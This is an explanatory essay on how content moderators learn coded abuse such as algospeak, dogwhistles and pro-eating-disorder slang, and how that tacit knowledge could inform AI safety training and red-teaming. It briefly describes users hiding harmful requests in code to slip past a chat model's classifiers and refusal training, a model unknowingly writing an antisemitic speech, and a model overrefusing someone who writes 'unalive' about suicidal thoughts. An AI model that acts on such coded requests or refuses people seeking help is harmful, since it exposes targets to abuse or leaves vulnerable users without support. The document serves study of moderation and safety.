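# Moderators' unwritten knowledge of coded abuse and its use in AI safety training

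## Coded harm, unwritten knowledge and safety training

Coded harm is abuse, threats or solicitation expressed in words, emoji or images whose harmful meaning is clear only to people who know the code. Content moderators, who decide whether posts and videos break a platform's rules, have to recognise coded harm in their ordinary work, and much of what they learn about it is never written in a manual.

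Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have to deal with users who write in code. Safety training, the part of a model's training meant to keep it from helping with harm, relies on human judgement, and two of its inputs depend heavily on what the people involved can recognise. The first is preference data, which record which of two or more model responses a rater judged better and are used to train the model. The second is red-teaming, in which people deliberately probe a model for harmful behaviour so that developers can measure and correct it. A moderator's ability to recognise coded abuse would be useful in both. It is hard to say how much of that ability reaches safety training, because researchers have mostly studied single steps between a moderator's judgement and a trained model's behaviour, and seldom the whole process.

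### Kinds of coded language

Algospeak is wording that people alter or substitute to avoid automated moderation. The motive may be harmless. A sex educator who writes "seggs" for "sex", for example, wants teenagers to find the video and software to overlook it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines algospeak as wording meant to exclude machines rather than people. The paper borrows the psychologist Herbert Clark's distinction between addressees, whom a speaker wants to reach, and bystanders, who merely overhear, and treats the moderation system as the bystander.

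Each further alteration to a message makes it harder for software to catch but also harder for people to read, until most of the audience can no longer understand it. Beyond that point, Fillies and colleagues classify algospeak as coded language, which only people with enough shared background can follow. That point depends on the audience, since a community with a long common history can understand more heavily altered messages than a group of strangers can. The same spelling can therefore be readable to most people on one forum but only to insiders on another.

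A dogwhistle is an expression with an innocent meaning for most readers and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. The standard example, from Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues' *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023), is "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" and some antisemites use to mean "Jewish". The speaker can always claim to have intended only the innocent meaning. Some dogwhistles, such as certain emojis in usernames, only signal the speaker's allegiance. Others, such as "cosmopolitan", also change what the sentence means. Mendelsohn and colleagues, who compiled a glossary of more than 300 dogwhistles, point out that readers cannot determine a dogwhistle's meaning from its form alone, and that researchers outside the in-group may not know that a given one exists.

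In-group slang is a looser category that covers words and images a community uses among its own members, whether or not the purpose is harmful. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use pictures of deer and fawns to romanticise frailty and malnourishment. In some of them, the word "accountability" appears beside the animals, and members understand it as a cue to post their height and weight in the comments. The same communities also use algospeak, such as "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", a term for images that promote extreme thinness. A platform can ban "th!nsp0" without losing much harmless content, but banning "accountability" would also remove posts from study groups and running partners.

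Codes of this sort are common enough to matter. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video platforms Douyin and Kwai, examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos from adolescents' recommendation feeds. Its annotators found 13 types of jargon standing in for harmful behaviour, and at least 11.05% of the videos contained one or more. The true share could be higher, because the count covered only titles, captions, on-screen text and speech transcripts, and would have missed codes conveyed by images alone. The figure also applies only to videos already identified as potentially harmful, so it does not measure how common codes are on the platforms as a whole.

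Reclaimed language poses the opposite problem, because it looks abusive but isn't. It is a slur that members of the group it targets use without hostile intent, as when Black friends greet each other with the n-word. One possible remedy is to ask an insider, meaning a member of the community that uses a code, whether or not that person is a moderator. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports how much insiders agree with each other. Its 21 annotators, from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, judged texts containing a slur that their own community has partly reclaimed, with 100 texts for each of three slurs. Agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

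Those numbers are very low, but they need careful interpretation because the annotators were few, came through professional networks in AI, and received no training in the task. Some of the disagreement probably arose because the texts were short and didn't show who was speaking to whom. Even so, the result casts doubt on obtaining a gold label, the answer that a scorer treats as correct, by asking a single member of the affected group.

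### Who moderates

Commercial moderators are paid, some as employees of the platform and many through outside contractors, often in another country. According to Just Tech's *Behind the Screen*, a summary of Sarah Roberts's book on the occupation, there are more than 100,000 of them, they sometimes review thousands of items a day, and their duties include training AI systems. Volunteer moderators are members of a community who look after its forum, chat server or discussion group, usually unpaid and often under rules the community has written. They tend to be insiders already, whereas a commercial reviewer may share little more than a language with the people whose posts they review.

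Enforcement guidelines are the detailed internal instructions that reviewers use to apply a platform's public policy. *Setting Up a Content Moderator for Success*, from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), uses a video of poppies as a running example to explain how they work. The flowers and the title, "My flower garden", are harmless, but the uploader's name is "Natural Opium 4 U". Guidelines have to specify which of these elements a reviewer should look at, in what order, and how much weight to give each.

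A platform can also write codes down in its guidelines, which may include lists of slurs and other key terms, along with guidance for particular regions and languages. TSPA gives the example of a word that has a humorous sense in Portuguese but not in English, so Portuguese reviewers need to know whether they may treat it as a joke. The platform's own trainers can teach staff and in-house contractors directly. With large outside vendors, the platform more often trains a few people, who then train everyone else. Some remarks and examples outside the official material are probably lost along the way, although the arrangement itself does not prove it. Information about a new code may well need to go in the opposite direction, from the reviewer who first notices it to the people who maintain the list.

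### Knowing more than one can tell

Philosophers have long discussed the idea that skilled people cannot fully explain their skill, and they usually start with Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, by Thornton, quotes the better-known version from Polanyi's 1967 book: "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist keeps upright without being able to say how. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, yet a verbal description would fit millions of others. The British police of Polanyi's day had a file of 550 facial features from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, but the result was still only one clue among several.

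Polanyi explained this by distinguishing focal from subsidiary awareness. A person has focal awareness of a whole, such as a face or a disease, and subsidiary awareness of the many particulars they rely on without attending to them in themselves. Shifting attention to the particulars tends to spoil the performance, as when someone repeats the word "table" twenty times and listens only to the sound. Analysis can still help, because studies of movement identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and trainers can use the findings. But Polanyi thought such studies were always incomplete, because the learner must also find the knack of putting the parts together.

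He made a similar point, directly relevant to data labelling, about teaching by example. Defining a word by pointing at examples leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by "an intelligent effort". A learner who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not say. Medical students read lists of symptoms, but they learn to diagnose at the bedside, under supervision. If moderation is similar, a moderator who has to justify a removal may name the emoji that stood out but not the dozen other things that made it look wrong.

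Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses reliably but has not stated, or cannot fully state, as rules. These are very different conditions, and the sociologist Harry Collins has done the most to distinguish them. His interest began with a type of laser that British laboratories were trying to copy in the 1970s. Collins visited six of the seven laboratories and found that no scientist had built one from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had got something essential from personal contact.

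Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words if someone made the effort. It stays unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret or, as Collins adds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or a group, and its main example is the rules of a living language. Riding a bicycle in traffic takes both balance and a grasp of how other road users behave, which, unlike the physics of balance, varies from place to place.

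The kinds differ in how far anyone can make them explicit. People can spell out relational knowledge a piece at a time. Science can in principle describe somatic knowledge, even if no cyclist could use the description; Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which a fast enough robot might follow. Collective knowledge cannot be made explicit "as far as we can foresee", in Collins's phrase, and people can acquire it only by spending time among those who have it. Collins leaves open that someone may yet produce a scientific account of social understanding. He also warns that the kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the person who has them. A moderator who says "I just know" may therefore be relying on a fact that could be written down in a sentence, or on a sense of a community that took years to form, and cannot tell which by introspection.

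Thornton objects that Collins shifts from discussing what people know to discussing the processes their knowledge is about. In the laser story, scientists copied designs with a suitably short electrical lead without knowing that its length mattered. Thornton doubts that this counts as knowledge at all, because nobody was responding to the length. The same objection applies to moderation, where good results alone do not show that a moderator understands the code. A moderator who removes the right posts because a colleague always removes similar ones may be copying a habit that will fail as soon as the code changes.

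The philosopher Stephen Turner disputes the category of collective tacit knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, he argues that Collins treats a claim about what understanding logically requires as though it were a fact about groups. Turner prefers an account in which people acquire their capacities through social contact, without a shared stock of knowledge behind them. The two positions agree on much about coded language, because both hold that a person learns it by dealing with other people. They disagree about whether a word has one communal sense for the learner to acquire. The disagreement that Chance and colleagues found among insiders fits Turner's account better, though evidence from 21 annotators cannot settle a philosophical dispute.

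### What a glossary entry leaves out

Collins's division separates two things that moderators know about a code word. One is its meaning, which anyone can add to a guideline in a sentence such as "In videos with pictures of fawns, 'accountability' invites viewers to post their height and weight." Until someone does, the meaning is relational tacit knowledge, unsaid because nobody asked or because the person who noticed it had no time to write it up. Such gaps are easy to close, at least one at a time.

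The other is a sense of when the word is hostile today, in this setting and from this speaker. A glossary entry for "cosmopolitan" is easy to write but nearly useless as a rule, because the word also appears in travel writing, in the name of a cocktail and in sincere arguments about trade. A reader who knows the antisemitic tradition can pick up on the hostile sense from the surrounding talk of disloyal elites and a nation under threat, and from a certain tone. Guidelines can include some of these cues as further conditions, but it is uncertain whether they can include all of them. If Collins is right about language, learning the rest depends on living among the people who use such language or on long exposure to what they write. Bodily knowledge probably matters least in this work, although reviewing at speed may train the eye in ways that reviewers cannot describe.

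The second kind is harder to write down because it changes over time. The associations of pro-eating-disorder content shift quickly, and according to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, K-pop imagery was less commonly linked with it before the early 2020s. A dogwhistle can also stop working once people openly point it out. In 1988 an outside group supporting George Bush for president ran a television advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man serving a life sentence for murder who had committed a rape while on temporary release from prison. The name worked as a racial signal until critics openly called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues found in the record of speeches in Congress that, soon afterwards, the politicians who mentioned Horton were more liberal on average and the name no longer functioned as a dogwhistle. An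 entry written in 1988 would soon have become misleading.

### Where the knowledge could enter a language model

During pretraining, a language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. That collection very likely includes coded posts, and Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that dogwhistles may slip into it without anyone noticing. It may also include news reports and glossaries that explain the codes. But Collins and Thorne (2026) argue in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* that expert judgement forms largely through conversation within closed groups, which models do not or cannot currently reach. Their example is a paper on gravitational waves that Collins sent to specialists. It looked professional, and one of them praised its equations and figures, but they all set it aside as fringe work. Their reasons included aspects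 of style they could not spell out and never having heard of the author.

Moderation teams also have closed conversations, in which colleagues argue over a doubtful post and a supervisor decides. The comparison with physicists is imperfect because online codes are mostly written, so a model can learn from many examples of how users write in them. It probably lacks the moderators' reasons for leaving one post up and taking down a near-identical one. Collins and Thorne also contend that models tend to get a trick question right once people have written about it. They attribute this to the new writing rather than to better reasoning, though that explanation is disputable. For codes, it is enough to make the weaker claim that a published explanation helps later models, but that users may have changed the code by the time the explanation appears.

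In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) describes language models as "retrospectively socialised" because people deliberately correct them after pretraining, trying to bring them into line with accepted ethics only once they can write fluently. Children get their moral grounding before they become fluent, or at least while they are learning language. Collins concludes that the public should watch closely who does the socialising. For coded abuse, what matters most is whether the people who write the rules and choose the answers would recognise the code.

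Developers can correct a model partly by writing principles that describe how it should behave. During training, they can have a model assess draft answers against these principles. A principle can name a particular code or call for attention to double meanings in general. Either way, it contains only what its writer could put into words, and the model has to supply the rest from pretraining.

Labelled examples can transmit judgements that the annotator could never have explained. People follow written instructions, called annotation guidelines, to mark posts as hateful or acceptable, or to pair a request with a good reply. Like Polanyi's pointing finger, a label does not specify which feature of the post mattered, so the model may learn the wrong one. The link to moderators is also easiest to observe here, because TSPA notes that platforms sometimes reuse enforcement decisions as training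 data for classifiers, programs that sort content into categories. Those classifiers sort posts, and it would be an inference to say that the same decisions also shape chatbots' replies.

The next step is preference comparison, in which a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model on many such choices to score new answers, then use its scores to train the language model further. The choices can convey knowledge of a code only if the prompt contains the code, the two answers handle it differently, and the rater notices. If both answers miss the hidden meaning, even an expert's choice between them will mostly reflect which was clearer or more polite.

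Red-team findings depend less on luck, since the tester writes the prompt. A tester who knows how a community solicits photographs or height-and-weight reports can try that exact wording. But a successful attack does not change the model by itself. Developers have to turn it into new training examples, a revised principle or a filter, and they can lose the tester's understanding if they keep the wording and drop the explanation.

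Finally, developers place classifiers around the model to screen what users send and what the model returns. Some learn from labelled examples. A policy-following classifier instead reads a written policy and a piece of content, then decides whether the content breaks the policy. Its operator can add a new code by editing a paragraph of the policy, without retraining the classifier. In form, this is the closest equivalent to a moderator with a rulebook, and it leaves open the same question of how to handle a case that the rulebook does not mention.

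### Judging a post and answering a request

Moderators' experience is with posts, whereas a chatbot's main task is to reply. A moderator applies a rule to a finished piece of content and chooses from a few actions; the examples in TSPA are to delete, allow and escalate. A model that recognises a code must still work out what to write. For example, three users might all mention "accountability" and fawn videos. A worried parent who wants to know what the word means should get a plain explanation. A user who asks for a caption for such a video should not get one, and may need support. A researcher compiling a list of warning signs needs detail that would be out of place in either of the other conversations.

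A moderator who misses a code leaves a harmful post online, but a model that misses one may write the harmful text itself. For example, a model asked for a rousing speech against "the cosmopolitan elite" can produce an antisemitic speech that contains no offensive word. Refusing too readily also does harm. "Unalive" is algospeak for killing or dying, and people use it to talk about their own suicidal thoughts. If a chatbot treats the word as an attempt at evasion and refuses to continue, someone asking for help doesn't get it.

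Reviewers and models also have different evidence available. A reviewer's screen may show the account's name, its followers, whether the owner is a minor and who reported the post. A model usually has the conversation and any background the company running the service supplies. But it can ask the user what they mean, which a reviewer working through a queue generally cannot do.

In the terms that Fillies and colleagues take from Clark, a coded request to a chat model is unusual because the machine is the addressee. On a social platform, the writer wants people to understand the code and the machine to miss it. A user seeking forbidden help from a chat model needs it to understand the code well enough to act on it, without triggering the classifiers around the model or the model's own training to refuse. Better understanding of codes can therefore both help and harm safety unless training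 also connects it to the right response.

Some records of moderators' work would be more useful than others for training a chatbot. TSPA distinguishes two kinds of review form. In a "decision first" form, the reviewer chooses the action straight away, which is quicker but riskier for subtle policies. In an "information first" form, the reviewer describes the content and software uses the description to determine the action. A note that a video uses a code word to solicit body measurements could help to train a chatbot as well as a filter. A record that says only "delete" would be of little use for a chatbot, which has no post to remove and still has to answer the person who wrote to it.

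## What interviews and fieldwork show about how moderators learn new codes

The fullest description of a moderator dealing with unfamiliar language comes from Nairobi, where contractors have reviewed posts in Kiswahili (Swahili) for Meta and TikTok. Elswah (2024) interviewed 23 people, 14 of them current or former moderators, for *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit. Almost all the moderators the contractors hired were Kenyan, but they reviewed posts from all over East Africa. When a post from Tanzania puzzled them, they used their own judgement or asked a colleague or a quality analyst, the person who checks and scores their decisions.

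One former moderator described guessing at the meaning of Tanzanian usage and then asking the analyst, who was also Kenyan and often didn't know either. The analyst would advise deciding the case anyway and flagging it for discussion at a later training session. The moderator lost points if the guess was wrong. The team came to understand Tanzanian usage "over time". In this account, the moderator had already removed the post or left it up before anyone discussed what it meant, so the discussion could only help with later posts.

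This moderator was talking about dialect, so it is an inference that moderators learn coded abuse the same way. Tanzanians weren't hiding what the expression meant, and any Tanzanian colleague could have explained it. But people who use a code to abuse others have reason to deny its meaning, and may replace it once moderators learn it.

Codes can also be harder to notice when they use familiar words. A reviewer who has never seen a word knows they don't understand it, whereas a dogwhistle looks like ordinary vocabulary. Elswah gives a similar example of regional variation. "Shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator might mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for a homophobic insult without thinking to check. The moderators Elswah quotes describe what they did once they were puzzled, but not how they first came to suspect a familiar word,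 which is probably the hardest part of recognizing a dogwhistle.

### Training before the first post

Initial training seems to give moderators little help with local codes. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the Kiswahili study with three other CDT studies, on Tamil, Quechua (a group of indigenous languages of the Andes) and the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia. Moderators said that training usually lasted two weeks and ended with two easy tests, one on dialects and one on policy. Trainers relied on Western examples, such as posts from American celebrities' pages. Recruiters had asked candidates little or nothing about what they knew of the region whose posts they would review.

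For *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) interviewed 14 people, including six current or former moderators, and heard of longer courses, which could last about a month and often required recruits to memorise the policies. This did not solve the problem of dialect, because employers then assigned moderators posts from anywhere in the Arab world, so a Tunisian might have to review posts from the Gulf.

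Moderators also have to remember rules that differ from place to place. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a leaf that people chew as a stimulant, but prohibited the same content from Tanzania. Moderators working under such regional rules told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied where, and some could not recall the details during the interview. They therefore have to learn the rules with the same limited time and memory they need for learning what posts mean.

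### Checking a guess with other people

Sama, the contractor that reviewed Facebook posts in Nairobi until early 2023, had a formal procedure for settling doubtful cases. Gebrekidan (2024), a former moderator there, described it in *Content moderation*, which draws on accounts from more than 15 former colleagues. Gebrekidan gathered these for the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project that helps data workers report on their own work. Each language team had one subject matter expert and one quality analyst. A group of experts in Dublin sent new policies to these two people, who passed them on to the moderators. Every two weeks, the team held a calibration session to discuss selected posts that moderators had disagreed about.

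Knowledge of a code is most likely to spread from one person to a whole team during calibration sessions. Someone who recognises an allusion can explain it to colleagues who took it literally, and the group can agree on how to treat it next time. But the sessions start from disagreements, so if every moderator misses a code, they will all make the same decision and the post won't come up for discussion. Two weeks is also a long gap between sessions. Sama expected a decision within 50 seconds, so a moderator working ten eight-hour shifts in that time could handle more than 5,700 posts.

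Discussion doesn't always produce an answer either. Sama put about 38 speakers of Amharic and Tigrinya in one Ethiopian team while the two groups were on opposing sides of the war in Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia. Gebrekidan calls their calibration sessions "another war zone" and reports that management could not resolve some of the disputes. These moderators were often insiders who knew the languages and politics very well, but they disagreed about how the hate speech policy applied, so a better glossary would not have helped much.

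Moderators sometimes write down what they have learned. Moderators reviewing Arabic posts for TikTok had a separate list of slurs for each part of the region. One told Elswah that the team had updated the slur spreadsheet, along with the names and flags of organisations. Experienced moderators found the official policies unclear, so they also wrote a list of interpretations for new colleagues. In Collins's terms, they were turning relational tacit knowledge into text. It is less clear whether their additions reached the platform's guidelines or stayed within the team.

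Former Quechua moderators had less success. Their policies were written in Spanish, and when a harmful Quechua term had no Spanish equivalent, they could find no clear violation to enforce, so the post stayed up even though they knew what the term meant. Elswah and colleagues add that moderators in these languages had little power to change policy, even when they were the company's resident experts.

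### How an interpretation becomes a habit

Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) offer a more general account in *To let content be or not be*, based on in-depth interviews with 16 commercial moderators in India. They analyse the work as sensemaking, a term from organisation studies for how people reach a workable interpretation of an ambiguous situation. They argue that four cognitive processes jointly influence the final judgement: pattern identification, subjective perceptions, shared knowledge and process optimisation.

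A hypothetical case shows how these might combine when a code is new. A moderator notices the same odd emoji under posts from similar accounts (pattern identification). The posts strike the moderator as sinister, partly because of personal experience (subjective perception). A colleague then explains what the emoji stands for (shared knowledge). Finally, the moderator settles on a quick way to handle every post that contains it, which would count as process optimisation. By then, the moderator may remove these posts almost automatically, including those where the emoji is innocent.

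Chatterjee and colleagues argue that skilled moderators remember how they interpreted a case and use that interpretation in future decisions. They describe everyday decisions as "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". On this account, a moderator looks for a reading that makes sense of the post and does not necessarily ask whether a colleague would read it the same way. This would explain how someone can become fast and confident with a code while being wrong about it. A moderator can retain a mistaken reading as easily as a correct one, and may do so until an audit or calibration session exposes it.

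### Where the meaning comes from

In the accounts that Elswah and Gebrekidan collected, moderators rarely describe looking up unfamiliar words online, and conditions at Sama discouraged it. A moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Ava Theodore said that during reviewing hours they could not leave their chairs, talk to co-workers or browse the internet to distract themselves, while cameras and supervisors watched. They also couldn't take their phones onto the floor. The rule against distraction may still have allowed a quick search for a word, but Elswah found that Kiswahili moderators lacked the time to investigate unfamiliar content. A search can also only find a code that somebody has already explained in public.

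The ban on talking is hard to reconcile with Elswah's finding that moderators asked colleagues for help. Perhaps some contractors or supervisors enforced it less strictly than others, or moderators evaded it. Sama's moderators did have a group chat, where they could easily have asked about a strange expression. Theodore remembered it as a place for GIFs and memes, and moderators also used it to beg for breaks. Nobody in Gebrekidan's report mentions using it to work out what a post meant.

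Moderators can also draw on what they know from their own communities, which may be the most valuable source for recognising coded harm. The best examples come from data labelling. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 AI specialists, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. One Tamil researcher's team had help from feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment in labelling terms such as "shuttlecock", a derogatory word for Muslim women who wear the burka. The survivors also recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of a wider pattern of harassment of Indian women online, because they had received such comments themselves. The researcher expected gig workers, who are usually men, to rate the phrase harmless. This is plausible given the team's experience, but the researcher did not report testing it.

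Another specialist recalled how quickly these codes change. During the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word "madoadoa", meaning "spots". By the 2022 election, they were using lyrics from a popular song about not being told what to do. Knowing the earlier term, whether from a list or from experience, would not have helped a moderator recognize the new code. A moderator who knew the song and followed Kenyan politics would have been more likely to notice the change.

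Companies do not always match posts with people who have that background. One industry practitioner interviewed by Shahid and colleagues said their company had assigned Kenyan moderators to label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Attempts to find better matches often failed because software could not reliably identify the language of a post. This is a single account, and it concerns labelling rather than live moderation, but it agrees with what Kenyan moderators told Elswah. Elswah is an author of both studies, though the people interviewed for each were different.

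Some reviewers never see the original words. In the Tamil study, moderators had to review posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language. If a coded Tamil expression came out as harmless English, a reviewer would be unable to notice the code or learn it from the post. The CDT studies also found that a company machine-translated some Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

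Users often know what a code means and can report it, but their reports may not convey the meaning. Elswah surveyed 143 social media users in Kenya and Tanzania, about 70% of whom had reported content at least once. Of those who had, about 46% said the platform had reviewed their report and acted on it. These answers are users' impressions and don't show whether any moderator learned from a report. Users also organise mass reporting to get a page taken down or silence someone, so a large number of reports is weak evidence that a post is harmful.

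Personal contacts at a platform can work much better than ordinary reports. A Tanzanian content creator told Elswah about repeatedly and unsuccessfully reporting a Facebook account that impersonated a relative. After a month the creator emailed a contact at Meta, and the account disappeared in under two hours. A policy employee at an American platform described passing cases from civil society organisations and academics to colleagues for review. An organisation that raises a case this way can explain why an innocent-looking phrase is a threat. But the explanation goes to a policy team, and the moderators who handle later examples will benefit only if that team passes it on.

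### Volunteer moderators and their own filters

Volunteer moderators can act on a new code without asking a policy team. On Reddit, a site of volunteer-run communities, they can give a program called AutoModerator their own lists of words and text patterns. The program can remove a matching post or hold it until a person has looked at it. A volunteer who learns what an expression means from an argument could have a filter running within a few hours.

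Jhaver, Birman and colleagues (2019) studied this arrangement in *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation*. They worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 others. They concluded that moderators needed tools for checking how well their automated rules performed and a shared repository for exchanging those rules. A volunteer can thus respond quickly to a new code but may not learn how many harmless posts the filter catches, and other communities may not hear about the code.

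A word filter also records only part of what the volunteer knows. It is sensible to hold posts containing an everyday word such as "accountability" for review, but volunteers must then judge them using the same unwritten knowledge as before. They have an advantage because they usually know the community and can ask its members what they meant.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform with about three million users, tries to use some of this local knowledge in a commercial service. It assigns moderators to posts from their own countries, so that Rwandans, for example, review content from Rwanda. Software removes spam and insults. It also takes down posts after several reports, and a moderator then makes the final decision on those posts. Digital rights activists praised the results to Elswah, but Elswah did not measure the platform's error rate. A service with hundreds of millions of users might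 also struggle to hire enough people from every place it serves.

### Speed targets and accuracy scores

Commercial moderators have very little time for each post. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues of quotas of 700 to 1,000 cases a day, which would leave roughly 30 to 40 seconds per case in an eight-hour shift. One TikTok moderator had between 20 seconds and a minute per video, and some moderators sped videos up to save time. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, which draws on three and a half months of fieldwork in India and 38 interviews with moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, describes moderators often having to decide within a few seconds.

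Under such targets, a moderator who stops to find out what an unfamiliar phrase means has less time for other posts. At Sama's rate, two minutes is enough time for two or three posts. The moderator may never see the phrase again, and colleagues who do see it will benefit only if someone tells them what it means. Writing in *The Conversation*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas warn that moderators default to faster options, and they recommend quick-access rulebooks and separate queues for particular violations. A specialised queue might also help moderators learn a code by showing them many examples close together, but it could equally lead them to see the code where it isn't present.

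Accuracy scores can give moderators a reason to find out what a post means, but they offer little reward for learning a rare code. Kiswahili moderators asked for help with Tanzanian posts partly because they feared that mistakes would lower their scores. At Sama, moderators needed 90% accuracy to earn a $100 bonus every three months. If one post in fifty contained a code that a moderator didn't know, and the moderator got only those posts wrong, the score would still be 98%.

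A score also depends on what the analyst knows. In Nairobi, a Kenyan analyst might read a Tanzanian post in the Kenyan way and mark down a moderator who had understood it correctly. The moderator would then have a financial reason to adopt the wrong meaning. No one interviewed described exactly this, but the former Kiswahili moderator's account shows how it could happen, since the person checking the answer lacked the same knowledge as the person giving it.

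Many moderators are in a weak position to object to such targets. A researcher quoted in the University of Queensland's (2025) announcement of the study by Chatterjee and colleagues said that many Indian moderators are new graduates who see the job as a way into the digital sector. Because jobs are scarce, they are unlikely to complain about their working conditions. They may be just as reluctant to tell a supervisor that the guidelines miss an insult that everyone at home would recognise.

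### Turnover, secrecy and movement between jobs

When moderators leave, they take with them whatever they have learned and not written down. According to Elswah, many of those working on Maghrebi Arabic left because of trauma, and their replacements needed a long time to understand the policies and the moderation system. Some of those who left said they would have stayed for higher pay, better work-life balance, and better psychological support. These changes would also help teams keep their knowledge of codes.

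A change of contractor can remove a whole team's knowledge at once. When Sama stopped moderating for Meta in January 2023, it laid off more than 180 moderators by Elswah's account and 260 by Gebrekidan's. Majorel took over the contract and recruited new people instead of the former Sama staff, who later included Majorel in a lawsuit. The new contractor could receive written policies and past decisions, but not what Sama's moderators had learned from three years of conversations about Amharic insults or Tanzanian slang.

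Secrecy limits whom moderators can ask about a code. Kiswahili moderators were not allowed to tell family or close friends about the policies, the posts they reviewed or the nature of their work, so they could hardly ask a relative what a post meant. One claimed to be "an IT agent". Some secrecy is justified. Elswah, citing research by Sarah Roberts, who interviewed commercial moderators for *Behind the Screen*, says companies first kept their rules secret so that users would not learn how to get round them. A published list of codes would also help people who wanted to invent new ones. But that is no reason to stop moderators from consulting a trusted group of insiders, and Elswah argues that companies now use secrecy far more widely than its original purpose required.

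Moderators in Kenya have nevertheless built their own networks. They meet regularly, exchange ideas in online groups and have formed a union with more than 150 members. The union's purpose is to improve working conditions, and the people Elswah interviewed did not describe it as a place to discuss codes. But it brings together people who have worked for different contractors, which few official channels seem to do. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 moderation professionals from industry and civil society and found that workers felt isolated from their closest peers.

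Knowledge also moves when the same person does several kinds of work. Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who worked in moderation, data labelling or red-teaming. Of these, 24 did both moderation and labelling, and four of the 24 also did red-teaming. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, referrals and companies, so the proportions may not hold across the industry. Still, the survey shows that some moderators also do work that feeds into AI systems.

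Gebrekidan reports that the Ethiopian team's work at Sama, including its moderation decisions, also helped to train and improve Facebook's automatic moderation, and that the same people labelled posts and removed them. This is an observed link between moderators and a classifier, though it rests on one insider's report. Nobody traced how a moderator's discovery of a particular code changed the classifier's behaviour.

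### What interviews can and cannot measure

Interviews are a good way to find out what moderators do when a post puzzles them, and almost the only way open to outsiders. Blackwell points out that direct research with moderators is rare because of non-disclosure agreements and their fear of losing their jobs. Those who do talk may be unusual, since several had left the job or were in a legal dispute with a former employer. Gebrekidan's main concern was also the harm the work did to moderators' mental health. These are reasons for some caution about descriptions of management, but they matter less for incidental details such as the calibration sessions, which nobody had an obvious motive to invent.

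Interviews can't measure how accurate moderators' decisions are. One Arabic-speaking moderator told Elswah that most errors came from a poor understanding of the language. The moderator was well placed to have an opinion, but had not counted the errors. Counting them would require a set of past decisions and a separate judgement of each post by people who knew the dialect or code. Even simple figures from memory need care. The TikTok moderator who spent at most a minute on each video also reported reviewing about 170 videos a day, which comes to less than three hours of work. Other duties or gaps between videos may explain the rest of the day, but such figures are not equivalent to a company's logs.

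Interviews may also overstate how much moderators learn from spoken explanations, because moderators can more easily recall a colleague explaining a word than how they came to recognize contempt in a polite sentence. A researcher sitting beside moderators might learn more, for example by asking why they hesitated over one post and not another, but contractors have little reason to allow this.

None of the interview studies described here measured how fast moderators learn a new term. The former Kiswahili moderator's "over time" could mean weeks or years. The length of initial training doesn't indicate the speed either, since moderators learned Tanzanian usage after they had finished training. To measure it, a researcher would need to know when the term first appeared in the queue, how each moderator handled it afterward, and what insiders thought the right decisions were. Companies probably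 already have some of this data. The software Meta used at Sama sent posts to moderators and tracked their performance, so its records might show when their decisions about a term began to change, but not whether the new decisions were correct.

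## Case records: when written rules miss an understood meaning

Unlike most interviews with moderators, appeal records include the posts being judged. The most detailed records come from the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts and respond publicly to its recommendations, which are not binding. Each full decision describes the post, lists Meta's reviews of it and reports Meta's answers to the Board's questions. In several cases, this is enough to compare what a coded expression meant with what the written rules required reviewers to do.

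### From public policy to word list

Meta publishes its rules as Community Standards, but reviewers work from more detailed Internal Implementation Standards. The public hate speech policy prohibits comparing an ethnic group to animals that a culture regards as inferior. According to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision, the internal version specifies that these animals include vermin. Guidelines also cover how parts of a post combine. In an example from TSPA, a video containing hate speech stays up if its caption condemns the speech. Review software may highlight listed keywords, which helps with known slurs but not with unlisted codes.

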